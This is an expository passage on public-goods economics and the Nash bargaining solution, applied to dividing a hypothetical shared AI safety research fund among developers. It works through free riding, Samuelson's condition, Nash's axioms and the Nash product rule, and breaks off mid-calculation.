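# Dividing shared AI safety funding by the product of utilities: the Nash bargaining solution and voluntary contributions to public goods

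## Why do parties who all want a public good pay too little for it?

The Nash product rule divides a shared pool of money among projects that the contributors value differently. Each contributor has a utility, a number that measures how much they value an outcome. The rule raises each utility to the power of that contributor's payment, multiplies the results, and selects the division with the highest product. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 proposed maximising a product of utilities as a solution to bargaining problems. It also has roots in an older theory of public finance that goes back to the economist Erik Lindahl. The rule suits funds that many parties pay into and all benefit from, such as a neighbourhood budget or, potentially, a safety research fund shared by competing AI developers.

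In a shared fund, each party has to decide how much to pay in, and someone has to decide how to divide the pool (the sum of all payments) among projects. The Nash product rule is a way to divide the pool. Deciding how much to pay is an older problem and in some ways a harder one, because parties who all want the same thing can still leave it badly underfunded.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. Street lighting and national defence are the usual examples. Some goods have only one of these properties. Anyone with a boat can catch fish in the open sea, but each catch leaves fewer for others. A cinema can show a film to a hundred people as easily as to one, but it can turn away anyone without a ticket. Economists call goods like the film "club goods". The Stanford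 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* notes that the line between club goods and public goods moves with technology, law and custom. Radio, for example, was a public good as long as stations had no way to stop people from tuning in.

If nobody can exclude those who don't pay, each party has a reason to let others pay. The encyclopedia's example is a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to two people, Bob and Sally. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth having. If Sally pays, Bob gains 25 by splitting the bill with her and 100 by paying nothing. If Sally doesn't pay, Bob loses 50 by paying alone and loses nothing by not paying. Bob therefore does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station never goes on air.

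Free riding is taking the benefit of something while others bear the cost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation is strongest when each party's benefit depends mainly on what others pay, when a party's own payment costs it more than it gets back from that payment, and when one party's choice has little effect on the rest. Large groups are more prone to free riding than small ones. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow, whereas among a thousand each "would lay the whole burden on others".

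Economists call an outcome efficient if no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Having no radio station is inefficient because Bob and Sally would both prefer to split the bill. For a pool of fixed size, the alternatives are other ways of distributing the same money.

A pool can fail that test even if everyone has paid generously. Suppose one donor values projects A and C equally, another values B and C equally, and each has $1 million to give. If the first gives to A and the second to B, each sees $1 million go to a project it values, but if both gave to C, each would see $2 million. In *Funding Public Projects*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) argue for the Nash product rule as a remedy for this kind of waste. They have in mind settings where underpayment is less of a worry, for instance because an employer matches donations or donors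 have already set money aside for charity. Their opening example is an Italian scheme that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to a single organisation. In 2017 more than 10 million people used it to direct over €300 million. Because each could name only one organisation, the scheme could not identify those that many of them would have been happy to support together.

*Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) showed that when parties give voluntarily to several public goods, they typically provide too little overall and also the wrong mix. Rival companies with no obligation to pay are in this position. A better way of dividing the pool can improve the mix, but it does not directly make the pool larger.

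### How much would be enough?

Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer in 1954, in a paper of two and a half pages called *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. Consider first an ordinary private good such as bread. A loaf feeds one household, so a household goes on buying until one more loaf is worth no more to it than the price. One more unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so everybody's benefit counts against its cost. The efficient amount is the one at which the parties' marginal benefits (what one more unit is worth to each) add up to the marginal cost (what one more unit costs to produce):

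MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Below that amount, another dollar produces more than a dollar in total benefit, and the parties could share the cost so that they all gain.

To see how far voluntary payment can fall short, take four developers who can each pay into a fund for safety research. Let G be the size of the fund in millions of dollars, and suppose the fund is worth 10·ln(G) million dollars to each developer, where ln is the natural logarithm. The figures are invented. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, so that going from 10 to 20 adds as much value as going from 20 to 40. (It also drops to minus infinity as the fund approaches zero, so the formula is only sensible for funds of a million dollars or more.)

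A developer that pays g, when the other three together pay R, ends up with a net gain of

10·ln(R + g) − g

Another million in the fund is worth 10/G to this developer, which is the derivative of 10·ln(G), and costs it 1. It keeps paying while 10/G is above 1 and stops when

10/G = 1, which gives G = 10.

All four developers stop at the same point, so the fund ends up with $10 million, or $2.5 million each if they share the cost equally. Samuelson's condition adds up the four marginal benefits instead:

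4 × (10/G) = 1, which gives G = 40.

| Situation | Fund | Payment by each payer | Net gain of a payer | Net gain of a non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | 10 | 2.5 | 20.5 | – |
| All four share the efficient amount | 40 | 10 | 26.9 | – |
| Three pay 10 and one pays nothing | 30 | 10 | 24.0 | 34.0 |

(All figures are in millions of dollars.)

Each developer would be $6.4 million better off with the larger fund. But once the other three have paid $10 million each, a further $1 million is worth only about a third of that (10/30) to the fourth, which does best to pay nothing and receive a payoff of $34.0 million. This problem is less severe than Bob and Sally's, because a developer facing an empty fund would pay the whole $10 million itself. Not paying is the better choice only when others pay enough, but this incentive still leaves the fund at a quarter of its efficient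 size.

More developers would widen the gap. Ten companies with the same preferences would still contribute only $10 million in total, while the efficient amount would rise to $100 million. If one of the original four valued the fund at 12·ln(G), it would pay the full $12 million itself, because at that size another million is worth only $0.83 million to each of the others.

Charging each developer according to what it says the fund is worth to it, which is roughly Lindahl's remedy, gives developers good reason to lie. If one of the four claimed to have no interest, the organiser would aim for a fund of 30 and charge that developer nothing, leaving it with the free rider's 34.0. Samuelson wrote that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", in a passage reproduced in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017). Hammond, in *The Economist as Social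 Physician*, a close reading of Samuelson's work on the subject, finds no workable alternative in the 1954 paper. Later economists devised schemes in which telling the truth is each participant's best strategy, but the best known, the Groves-Clarke mechanism, needs large side payments to the participants.

### What happens when everyone decides alone

The $10 million fund is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no party wants to change what it does given what the others are doing. (This is a different idea of Nash's from the product of utilities.) In 1986 the economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian worked out the general theory in *On the private provision of public goods*. In their model each party divides its income between its own spending and a gift to the public good, and cares about its own spending and the total of all gifts. They proved that there is exactly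 one equilibrium under weak assumptions, mainly that a richer party wants more of both its own spending and the public good. The four developers don't quite meet this assumption, because how large a fund they want doesn't depend on their income. As a result, the total in the example is fixed at $10 million, but the split among the developers is not. One developer could pay all of it, and none of the four would have a reason to change its contribution.

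The paper's best-known result is that a small transfer of income among contributors leaves the total unchanged. Suppose two contributors each have an income of 30 and the utility ln(own spending) + ln(fund). Each pays in until its own spending equals the fund, so both pay 10, the fund is 20, and each has 20 left to spend. If 5 is then moved from one to the other, making their incomes 25 and 35, the poorer one cuts its contribution to 5 and the richer one raises its contribution to 15. The fund is still 20 and both still spend 20 on themselves, so neither's utility changes.

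Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, trace the result to a 1983 paper by Peter Warr and give a short proof. When the contributors' conditions for an optimal gift are added up, their separate incomes drop out, so the size of the fund can depend only on their total income. The result fails if the transfer involves someone who gives nothing, or if it is big enough to make a contributor stop giving. If the transfer in the example is 12 instead of 5, the poorer party is left with 18 and gives nothing. The richer party gives half of its 42, and the fund rises to 21.

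Similar reasoning implies that outside donations wouldn't increase the total. If a philanthropist put $5 million into the four developers' fund, the developers would cut their combined payments to $5 million, and the total would stay at $10 million. In practice, most of the studies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews find that public money displaces private giving only a little or not at all. Two studies of public radio estimate that private giving falls by 12 to 19 cents for each government dollar. The model seems to get the direction of the response right but greatly overstate its size.

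### Voluntary giving in the laboratory

Experiments show more directly how people behave. In the usual design, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common account. The experimenter multiplies the amount in the account and divides it equally among the members. With ten players, €10 each and a doubled account, everyone ends up with €20 if all give everything. If one player gives nothing while the other nine give everything, that player ends up with €28. A purely selfish player who understands the game gives nothing, whatever the others do.

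People give much more than that, at least at first. Burton-Chellew and West pooled 237 games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. Contributions started at 49% of the money available and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round on average. At that pace, they would be down to about 27% by the tenth round.

Researchers disagree about why giving declines. *The stability of conditional cooperation* describes two main camps. One holds that many players are willing to give as long as others do, and give less after meeting free riders. The other holds that many players are selfish but confused, and take a few rounds to learn that giving costs them money. Burton-Chellew and West favour confusion, and some of their evidence is hard to explain otherwise. In ten games where giving everything was best for both the giver and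 the group, players still began by giving only about 66% of what they had. But other researchers, using a method that controls for what players expect of each other, have estimated that only 4–10% of participants are confused. A later experiment, *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, varied what players could see. Over nine rounds, giving fell from 49% to 18% among players who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only information about the other players. Learning seems to explain most of the decline, though probably not all of it.

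Unlike players in the standard game, the four developers each serve their own interests best by funding something, though not enough. In *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund review experiments with that feature. Average giving was again near half of the available money, even in games where selfish players were predicted to give 20%, 25% or 35%. When the experimenters replaced curved payoff functions with simpler ones made of straight segments, average giving moved towards the prediction as players gained experience. Some of the apparent generosity in the earlier games may therefore have come from players' difficulty understanding the payoffs.

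Groups give less when their members have unequal resources. Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, combined individual data from 24 experiments and found that groups with equal resources gave 58.6% of their money, while unequal groups gave 45.6%. Both figures are high compared with those in the larger collection, perhaps because some of these experiments let players punish or talk to one another. Within unequal groups, richer members gave 43.2% of what they had and poorer members gave 55.3%, and the gap widened as inequality grew.

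It is unclear how much of this applies to companies. A developer with a finance department should notice sooner than a student volunteer that a payment loses money, so any giving in experiments that comes from confusion is a poor guide to corporate behaviour. The willingness to pay when others visibly pay could carry over better, particularly among a few firms that deal with each other repeatedly. Face-to-face discussion also raises giving in experiments, and developers can meet to discuss their contributions.

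### Is safety research a public good?

Published scientific ideas, including safety research, are public goods. If a developer publishes a method for detecting deceptive behaviour in an AI model, its rivals can use it without depleting it. The engineers and computing time needed to apply the method are still private goods. The encyclopedia similarly distinguishes the idea of a steam engine from any particular engine.

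Developers can also keep their results to themselves. Suppose each of the four in the earlier example does the same research in secret and benefits only from its own spending. None can free ride on the others, so each spends $10 million, and together they spend $40 million, the efficient total. But they are paying for the same discoveries four times. Each has only $10 million worth of research to draw on and nets 13.0, less than the 20.5 it would get from the underfunded public fund.

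A fund that shares its results only with members produces a club good. The members avoid duplicating work and can exclude companies that don't pay, so nobody outside collects the free rider's 34.0, although each developer still has to decide whether to join. But if membership doesn't depend on how much a company pays, each member will be tempted to pay the minimum. The fund also can't keep every benefit from outsiders. If a members-only technique prevents a serious accident, outsiders are also spared the harm and any public backlash against the industry.

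A method that makes AI systems safer may also make them more reliable and therefore easier to sell. A developer that shares such a method can still use it, but loses any competitive advantage it had from being the only one with it. In Samuelson's condition, that loss counts against the benefits to everyone else. Using the formula 10·ln(G) for every developer would therefore overstate the value of sharing this kind of research.

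Samuelson's critics objected in 1955 that most of what governments provide doesn't fit his definition of a public good. He agreed that his definition described an extreme case, and said most real examples mix public and private. Safety research is also a mix, in proportions that vary by project. An openly published test for dangerous behaviour is close to a pure public good, while a security fix for one company's own servers is mostly a private one.

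## Why multiply utilities rather than add them?

Any way of dividing a pool will suit some contributors better than others. Adding up everyone's utility and choosing the division with the highest total makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same for every party, and there is no agreed way to check that it does. Multiplying utilities avoids this problem, and the argument for it comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash asked how much two people should each expect to gain from a deal that neither can impose on the other.

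### Nash's bargaining problem

Each possible agreement is a point on a graph whose axes are the two parties' utilities. The set of these points is U, and the fallback point d = (d₁, d₂) gives the utility each party gets if they reach no agreement. Nash's theory uses only U and d. He assumed that both parties are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. Earlier economists had tended to attribute the outcome to "bargaining ability", which *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes as vague.

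A party's utilities are measured from its choices between gambles. If it is indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. Such choices determine how large one difference in utility is compared with another, but the unit and zero point remain arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The parties can also draw lots between two agreements, so U is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two points of U is also in U. U is bounded and includes its edge, which guarantees that a best point exists. A party would refuse any agreement that leaves it below its fallback, so those agreements drop out. At least one of the remaining agreements makes both parties better off than their fallbacks.

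A bargaining solution is a function f that picks one point, f(U, d), for every problem of this kind. Nash wrote down properties, or axioms, that a reasonable solution should have, and proved that only one solution has them all. Modern treatments such as Osborne's lecture notes *Microeconomic Theory II* (2018) list four axioms. Nash numbered only three, because his definition of utility already included scale invariance.

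| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No other agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other. | If v is in U and v ≥ f(U, d), then v = f(U, d). |
| Symmetry | If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they do equally well. | If d₁ = d₂, and (b, a) is in U whenever (a, b) is, then f₁ = f₂. |
| Scale invariance | Changing the unit or zero point of a party's utility doesn't change the agreement. | If each vᵢ in U and each dᵢ becomes αᵢvᵢ + βᵢ and αᵢdᵢ + βᵢ, with αᵢ > 0, then fᵢ becomes αᵢfᵢ + βᵢ. |
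| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome. | If U′ is part of U and f(U, d) is in U′, then f(U′, d) = f(U, d). |

The only solution that satisfies all four is the point of U that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

the product of the two parties' gains over the fallback.

### Why only the product satisfies the axioms

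It is routine to check that maximizing the product satisfies the axioms, but harder to show that no other solution does. The proof here follows the lecture notes of Demuynck (2026), *Bargaining Solutions*, which stay close to Nash's own argument. Let z be the point of U with the highest product of gains.

1. Measure each party's gain as a fraction of its gain at z, so that x₁ = (u₁ − d₁)/(z₁ − d₁), and likewise for x₂. The fallback is now (0, 0) and z is (1, 1). Dividing by constants doesn't change which point has the highest product, so no feasible point has x₁x₂ above 1.
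2. No feasible point can have x₁ + x₂ above 2 either. If one did, the parties could also reach every point on the line between it and (1, 1). At a small fraction ε of the way along that line, the product is 1 + ε(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ε²(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1). For small enough ε the last term hardly matters and the product is above 1, which step 1 ruled out.
3. Now take the whole triangle of points where x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 and neither number is negative. This triangle contains every feasible point. It is symmetric, so the parties must gain equally, and efficiency puts the solution on the sloping edge. The only such point is (1, 1).
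4. Cut the triangle back down to the agreements that are really available. The point (1, 1) is among them, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is still the solution. Scale invariance then allows a return to the original units, where (1, 1) is z.

### A worked bargain

Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Each values a collection of items at the sum of the items' individual values to him.

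| Item | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

If they don't trade, both keep what they have and gain nothing. The trade with the highest product is the one in which Bill hands over the book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack hands over the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up 8 and receives 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. Other criteria lead to different trades:

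| What the rule maximises | Change from Nash's trade | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of gains | – | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| Sum of gains | Bill keeps the ball | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| Smallest gain | Jack has a 7 in 8 chance of keeping the knife | 6.75 | 6.75 | 13.5 | 45.6 |

The sum of gains is highest when each item goes to whoever values it more, so Bill would keep the ball, which is worth more to him than to Jack. But the sum takes no account of who gains. If Bill gave only the book for the pen, toy and knife, the sum would also be 18, and Bill would get all of it. Maximising the smallest gain instead takes no account of the total. Compared with the Nash solution, it lowers Bill's gain by 5.25 to raise Jack's by 1.75.

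Whether a change raises the product depends on the percentage by which it changes each party's gain. If Bill hands over the ball, his gain falls by 14% (from 14 to 12) and Jack's rises by 25% (from 4 to 5), so the product goes up. Letting Jack keep the knife for certain would raise Jack's gain by 40% but halve Bill's, so the product would go down. The product is also zero whenever either party gains nothing, so maximizing it never leaves a party without a gain if some agreement would benefit everyone.

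Now suppose Jack reports the same preferences in different units, multiplying all his numbers by 20. Every item is then worth more to Jack than to Bill, so maximising the sum would send all nine to Jack. If Bill could veto any trade that made him worse off, maximising the sum would still leave him with no gain. Maximising the smallest gain would instead favour Bill, cutting Jack's gain from 6.75 to about 0.86 in the old units, because Jack's gains now look 20 times larger. The product of the two gains rises by the same factor of 20 for every possible trade, so the trade with the highest product stays the same.

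Bill and Jack both know what they want, but neither can show that one point on his scale is equal to one point on the other's. Companies that rate research projects would have the same problem. If the organiser added up their ratings, each company would have a reason to inflate all of its numbers. Multiplying the ratings removes that incentive, though a company could still misstate how much it likes one project compared with another.

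The choice between sums and products matters less when the parties can pay each other. If a unit of utility were worth the same amount of money to Bill and Jack, they could make a trade worth 18 in total and divide the gain using cash payments. Nash's solution would then give each of them 9, which maximises both the sum and the smallest gain. But a research fund pays projects, so its contributors can't easily compensate one another.

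In the barter, maximizing the product gives Bill more than equalizing gains would and less than maximizing the sum would. Rachmilevitch (2023) notes that Nash's point always lies between the point with equal gains and the one with the highest sum. This is because, in the units of step 1 of the proof, z has the highest sum of any feasible point and also gives both parties the same gain.

### More parties and unequal weights

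With n parties, the solution maximises the product of all n gains. The proof is nearly the same, but the gains in step 2 now add up to at most n.

The parties may also count unequally. Without the symmetry axiom, the theory allows each party a weight, which appears as an exponent:

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂

Anbarci and Sun credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with introducing these asymmetric solutions and deriving them from axioms in 1972. If two parties divide $100, value every dollar equally and get nothing if they fail to agree, each receives a share proportional to its weight, so weights of 3 and 1 give $75 and $25. In the barter, doubling Jack's weight would mean tossing a coin to decide who gets the knife, with expected gains of 9 for Bill and 6 for Jack.

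Giving a party a weight of 2 squares its gain in the product, which has the same effect as counting that party twice. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, connected unequal weights with replicated parties in this way. This helps explain why contributions to a pool could serve as weights. A contributor who paid $2 million would count the same as two contributors with identical preferences who paid $1 million each.

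### From bargains to social welfare

Nash used the product of utilities to work out what rational bargainers should expect, while someone dividing a fund uses it to judge which outcome is best. *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, a 1979 paper by Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, made this change of purpose explicit. It replaces the fallback with an imaginary state that is among the worst possible for everyone, and gives axioms under which society should rank outcomes by the product of everyone's gains over that state. Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms of the gains, so a further unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has gained little.

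Using the product to divide a shared fund requires assumptions that bargaining theory does not supply. One is that only utilities matter. The economist Moulin's textbook describes a version of this view for small allocation problems, in which the organiser can measure each party's benefit from the allocation separately from everything else about that party, and can ignore anyone the allocation doesn't concern. Within this framework, Moulin arrives at three main criteria: the sum of utilities, the smallest utility and the product. The framework fits a safety fund less well, since much of the benefit would go to people who don't contribute.

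Another difficulty is that maximising the product can give less money to people who are more cautious about risk. Suppose two people divide $100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One has a utility equal to the dollars received, while the other is more cautious and has a utility equal to their square root. Maximising the product gives the cautious person only about $33. That makes sense as a prediction, because people who fear a breakdown tend to settle for less, but it is harder to defend as a fair division. Binmore and his co-authors write that their own theory of bargaining has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is.

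The product can still be a sensible criterion for a fund, but it has to be justified by how it divides the money. Changing the units in which a party's utility is measured doesn't change the division, and every party gains something whenever all of them could gain together. These properties are useful whether or not anyone bargains.

### Should unchosen options matter?

Most criticism of Nash's axioms concerns independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose two parties divide $100, value every dollar equally and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each gets $50 by symmetry. If a new law then caps the second party's share at $50, the equal split is still possible, so independence requires the parties to keep it. But a critic would expect the law to strengthen the first party's position, because it halves the most the second party can get and leaves the first party's maximum unchanged.

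Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a solution that responds to such changes. It selects the efficient agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could gain from any feasible agreement. In the example, these maximums are $100 and $50, so the first party gets $66.67 and the second gets $33.33. This solution keeps the other three axioms but replaces independence with monotonicity, which requires that neither party end up with less if more agreements become possible and neither party's maximum changes.

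Nash's solution can violate monotonicity. Suppose two companies plan to share a testing facility, and their possible gains are (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and lotteries over these. The product is highest at (75, 75). A better design then makes (100, 70) possible as well. For any given gain to the first company, the second can now gain at least as much as before, and usually more. But the highest product is now at (100, 70), so the second company loses 5 because the options improved. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, both companies' gains would rise from 75 to about 77.

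Nash anticipated some of this criticism. He argued that if two rational people agree that a certain bargain is fair, they should also be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other possible bargains, which leaves them with fewer options but the same fair bargain. This argument is convincing when the parties give up options voluntarily, but less so when something outside their control removes one side's best options.

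Kensei Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, distinguishes two cases. The criticism of independence of irrelevant alternatives has force when the outcome should reflect bargaining power. It loses that force when there is already a measure of welfare to maximise, because the best option on a list is still the best after others are removed. Scale invariance then becomes the doubtful axiom, since there is no need to ignore the units of utility if people's welfare can be compared. An organiser who divides a fund by a fixed formula is closer to this second case, but still has good reason to keep scale invariance if they can't compare contributors' utilities.

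Nakamura also studies a compromise that applies independence only when all parties have the same maximum, both before and after the change. This gives a family of solutions with Nash's at one extreme and Kalai and Smorodinsky's at the other. These two solutions can give similar results. In Bill and Jack's barter, Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives gains of about 11.2 and 5.3, compared with Nash's 12 and 5.

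Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* proved that Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution can be inefficient with three or more parties, and that no efficient solution then keeps all its other properties. Suppose a pool can pay for project A, which contributors 1 and 3 value, or project B, which contributors 2 and 3 value. Each contributor's gain is the share of the pool that goes to projects it values. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each contributor the same fraction of its maximum gain. That maximum is 1 for all three, so their gains must be equal. But contributor 3 always gains as much as the other two combined, so the gains can only be equal if nobody gets anything. Maximising the product instead splits the pool equally between the projects, for gains of (0.5, 0.5, 1). Allowing contributor 3 to throw away half its benefit would make all three gains 0.5,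 but wouldn't help anyone.

### What happens when people haggle

Nash's axioms describe an outcome but not the negotiation that leads to it. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simple negotiation in which two parties take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's offer. Both would rather have a given deal today than tomorrow. Rubinstein proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is only one outcome if neither side can make empty threats, and that the parties agree at once. If they divide $1 and each values a dollar next round at 90 cents now, the first to propose gets about 53 cents. If a dollar next round is worth 99 cents now, the split is nearly equal.

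Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected such games to Nash's solution. One of their two models replaces impatience with a risk p that negotiations break down after each refusal. Let u be the pair of utilities when party 1 proposes and v the pair when party 2 proposes. A proposer offers just enough to make the other accept, so the responder's gain over the breakdown payoff is 1 − p times what it would gain by proposing in the next round:

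v₁ − d₁ = (1 − p)(u₁ − d₁) and u₂ − d₂ = (1 − p)(v₂ − d₂)

Together these equations imply that u and v have the same product of gains. As p shrinks towards zero, the two proposals converge on the point where the product is highest. Self-interested haggling can therefore lead to Nash's solution even if neither party cares about his axioms.

In the model with impatience, a more patient party gets a larger exponent. This justifies unequal weights based on patience, but using contributions as weights needs a separate argument. The result also depends on there being only two parties. The survey by Binmore and colleagues includes a three-party example by Avner Shaked. If each party values a dollar next round at 50 cents or more, any division can be an equilibrium, including one that gives everything to a single party. Requiring parties to ignore earlier rounds restores a single outcome, which is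 close to equal shares when delay reduces a dollar's value only slightly. The haggling model therefore gives weaker support for multiplying utilities when a fund has four or five developers than when it has two.

### Choosing the fallback

What each party gets if they fail to agree, its fallback, can matter as much as the formula. When two parties divide $100 and value every dollar equally, Nash's solution gives each its fallback plus half of what remains. If both fallbacks are zero, they get $50 each. If the first party's fallback is $30 and the second's is zero, the first gets $65 and the second gets $35.

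The fallback is easily confused with an outside option. Osborne contrasts two inventors, who may lose everything if a rival beats them to market, with a buyer who can walk away and try another seller. The inventors don't control whether their bargaining breaks down, and the proper fallback is what they would get if it did. The buyer has an outside option. When the two sides alternate offers, an outside option worth $30 makes no difference to someone who expects $50 from the bargain, because a threat to leave for less isn't credible. An option worth $60 raises that person's share to $60, whereas treating it as the fallback would give $80. A developer that can leave a shared fund and pay for its own projects resembles the buyer.

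A rule that multiplies whole utilities, as the Nash product rule for pools does, sets every fallback at zero, so contributors don't have to agree on what would have happened without the fund. Fixing the fallback at zero also removes a reason to make threats. In Nash's 1953 bargaining model, each party commits in advance to what it will do if talks fail, and uses this threat to shift the fallback in its own favour.

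Setting each party's utility without an agreement to zero is accurate if the money would then achieve nothing. Companies that could spend it on their own research and read whatever the others published would usually get more than zero without an agreement. If one of two parties could get 60 alone and the other nothing, multiplying their whole utilities would still divide 100 equally, and the first would do better to stay out than to accept 50.

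## How does the rule divide a pool among projects?

Since the Nash product rule sets every fallback at zero, an organiser needs only two things from each contributor: a payment and a value for each project. Brandl and colleagues build their model from these. Contributor i pays Cᵢ into the pool and values each dollar that goes to project x at uᵢ(x). A project is acceptable to a contributor if this value is above zero. A distribution δ gives an amount δ(x) to each project, and the amounts add up to the pool. Contributor i's utility is the total value of that spending, added up over all projects x:

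uᵢ(δ) = Σₓ δ(x) × uᵢ(x)

Utility is linear, so the ten-millionth dollar to a project is worth as much as the first, and funding one project doesn't make another more or less useful. In the simplest case, contributors only say which projects they approve of. Each approved project has a value of 1 and every other project a value of 0, so a contributor's utility is the number of dollars that go to projects it approves. The model assumes that contributors report their values honestly.

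Taking logarithms turns the product of utilities into a sum and the exponents into multipliers, so the rule selects the distribution that maximises

C₁ × ln u₁(δ) + C₂ × ln u₂(δ) + … + Cₙ × ln uₙ(δ).

The result is efficient, because any change that helped one contributor and hurt none would raise this sum. It also gives something to every contributor with an acceptable project.

### Why the exponents have to be the contributions

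Suppose one contributor pays $3 million and values only project A, while another pays $1 million and values only project B. If both utilities had an exponent of 1, the product would be highest with $2 million for each project. A third of the first contributor's money would then go to a project it doesn't value, so it would do better to fund A outside the pool. With exponents of 3 and 1, the product is highest with $3 million for A and $1 million for B.

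The exponents must be proportional to the contributors' payments. If two contributors value none of the same projects, the rule splits the pool between their projects in the ratio of their exponents, so each contributor's projects receive the amount it paid in only if that ratio equals the ratio of their payments.

Equal exponents would also reward a contributor for posing as several. A company could register a subsidiary, pay half its contribution through it, and count twice. When payments are the exponents, the company gains nothing by splitting its contribution.

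A party that pays nothing has an exponent of zero, so its utility drops out of the product, however much the projects affect that party. Efficiency in this model therefore covers only the parties that pay.

### Two contributors and two projects

Brandl and colleagues illustrate the rule with two contributors who each pay 1.

| | Value of a dollar to a | Value of a dollar to b | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
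| Contributor 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contributor 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Let x be the amount that goes to project a, so that b gets 2 − x. Contributor 1's utility is x. Contributor 2's is x + 3(2 − x), or 6 − 2x. The product is

x(6 − 2x) = 6x − 2x²

and its derivative, 6 − 4x, is zero at x = 1.5. The rule gives 1.5 to a and 0.5 to b. Other ways of dividing the pool of 2 give a lower product:

| Distribution | To a | To b | Utility of 1 | Utility of 2 | Sum | Product |
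|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of utilities | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Each contributor funds its favourite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Nash product rule | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Everything to a | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

All four distributions are efficient, because contributor 1 always gains from moving money to a and contributor 2 always gains from moving it to b, so we can't use efficiency to choose among them. We can instead compare the products of the contributors' utilities. The product is higher in the third row than in the second, because going from the second to the third raises contributor 1's utility by 50% and lowers contributor 2's by only 25%.

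Contributor 2 would prefer the second row. The rule doesn't guarantee that everyone does better than if each had paid for its own favourite, but it does give contributor 2 a utility of 3, the same as if only contributor 2 had paid in its dollar.

If the contributors pay C₁ and C₂, the same calculation gives 1.5 × C₁ to project a, or the whole pool if that is less.

| Payments of 1 and 2 | To a | To b | Utility of 1 | Utility of 2 |
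|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When contributor 2 pays a second dollar, the rule gives all of it to b. When contributor 1 pays a second dollar, the rule gives that dollar to a and also moves 50 cents from b to a. This leaves b with nothing, although it is contributor 2's favourite by a wide margin.

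### How to check that a distribution is the right one

One more dollar for project x raises contributor i's utility by uᵢ(x), which is a fraction uᵢ(x)/uᵢ(δ) of what it already has. Weighting these fractions by the payments and adding them up gives a score for the project:

score of x = Σᵢ Cᵢ × uᵢ(x)/uᵢ(δ)

This is the rate at which the sum of logarithms grows as money goes to x. If a funded project had a lower score than another project, moving a little money from it to the other would raise the sum. So at the best distribution, all funded projects have the same score, λ, and no unfunded project has a higher one.

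To find λ, multiply each project's score by the amount it receives and add up over all projects. Since every funded project scores λ, the total is λ times the pool. But contributor i's part of the total is

Cᵢ × Σₓ δ(x)uᵢ(x)/uᵢ(δ) = Cᵢ × uᵢ(δ)/uᵢ(δ) = Cᵢ,

so the total is also the sum of all payments, which is the pool. Therefore λ = 1. Every funded project scores exactly 1 and every unfunded project scores 1 or less. The converse holds too: because the sum of logarithms is a concave function, any distribution that meets these conditions has the highest product.

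For the first example, where the utilities are 1.5 and 3:

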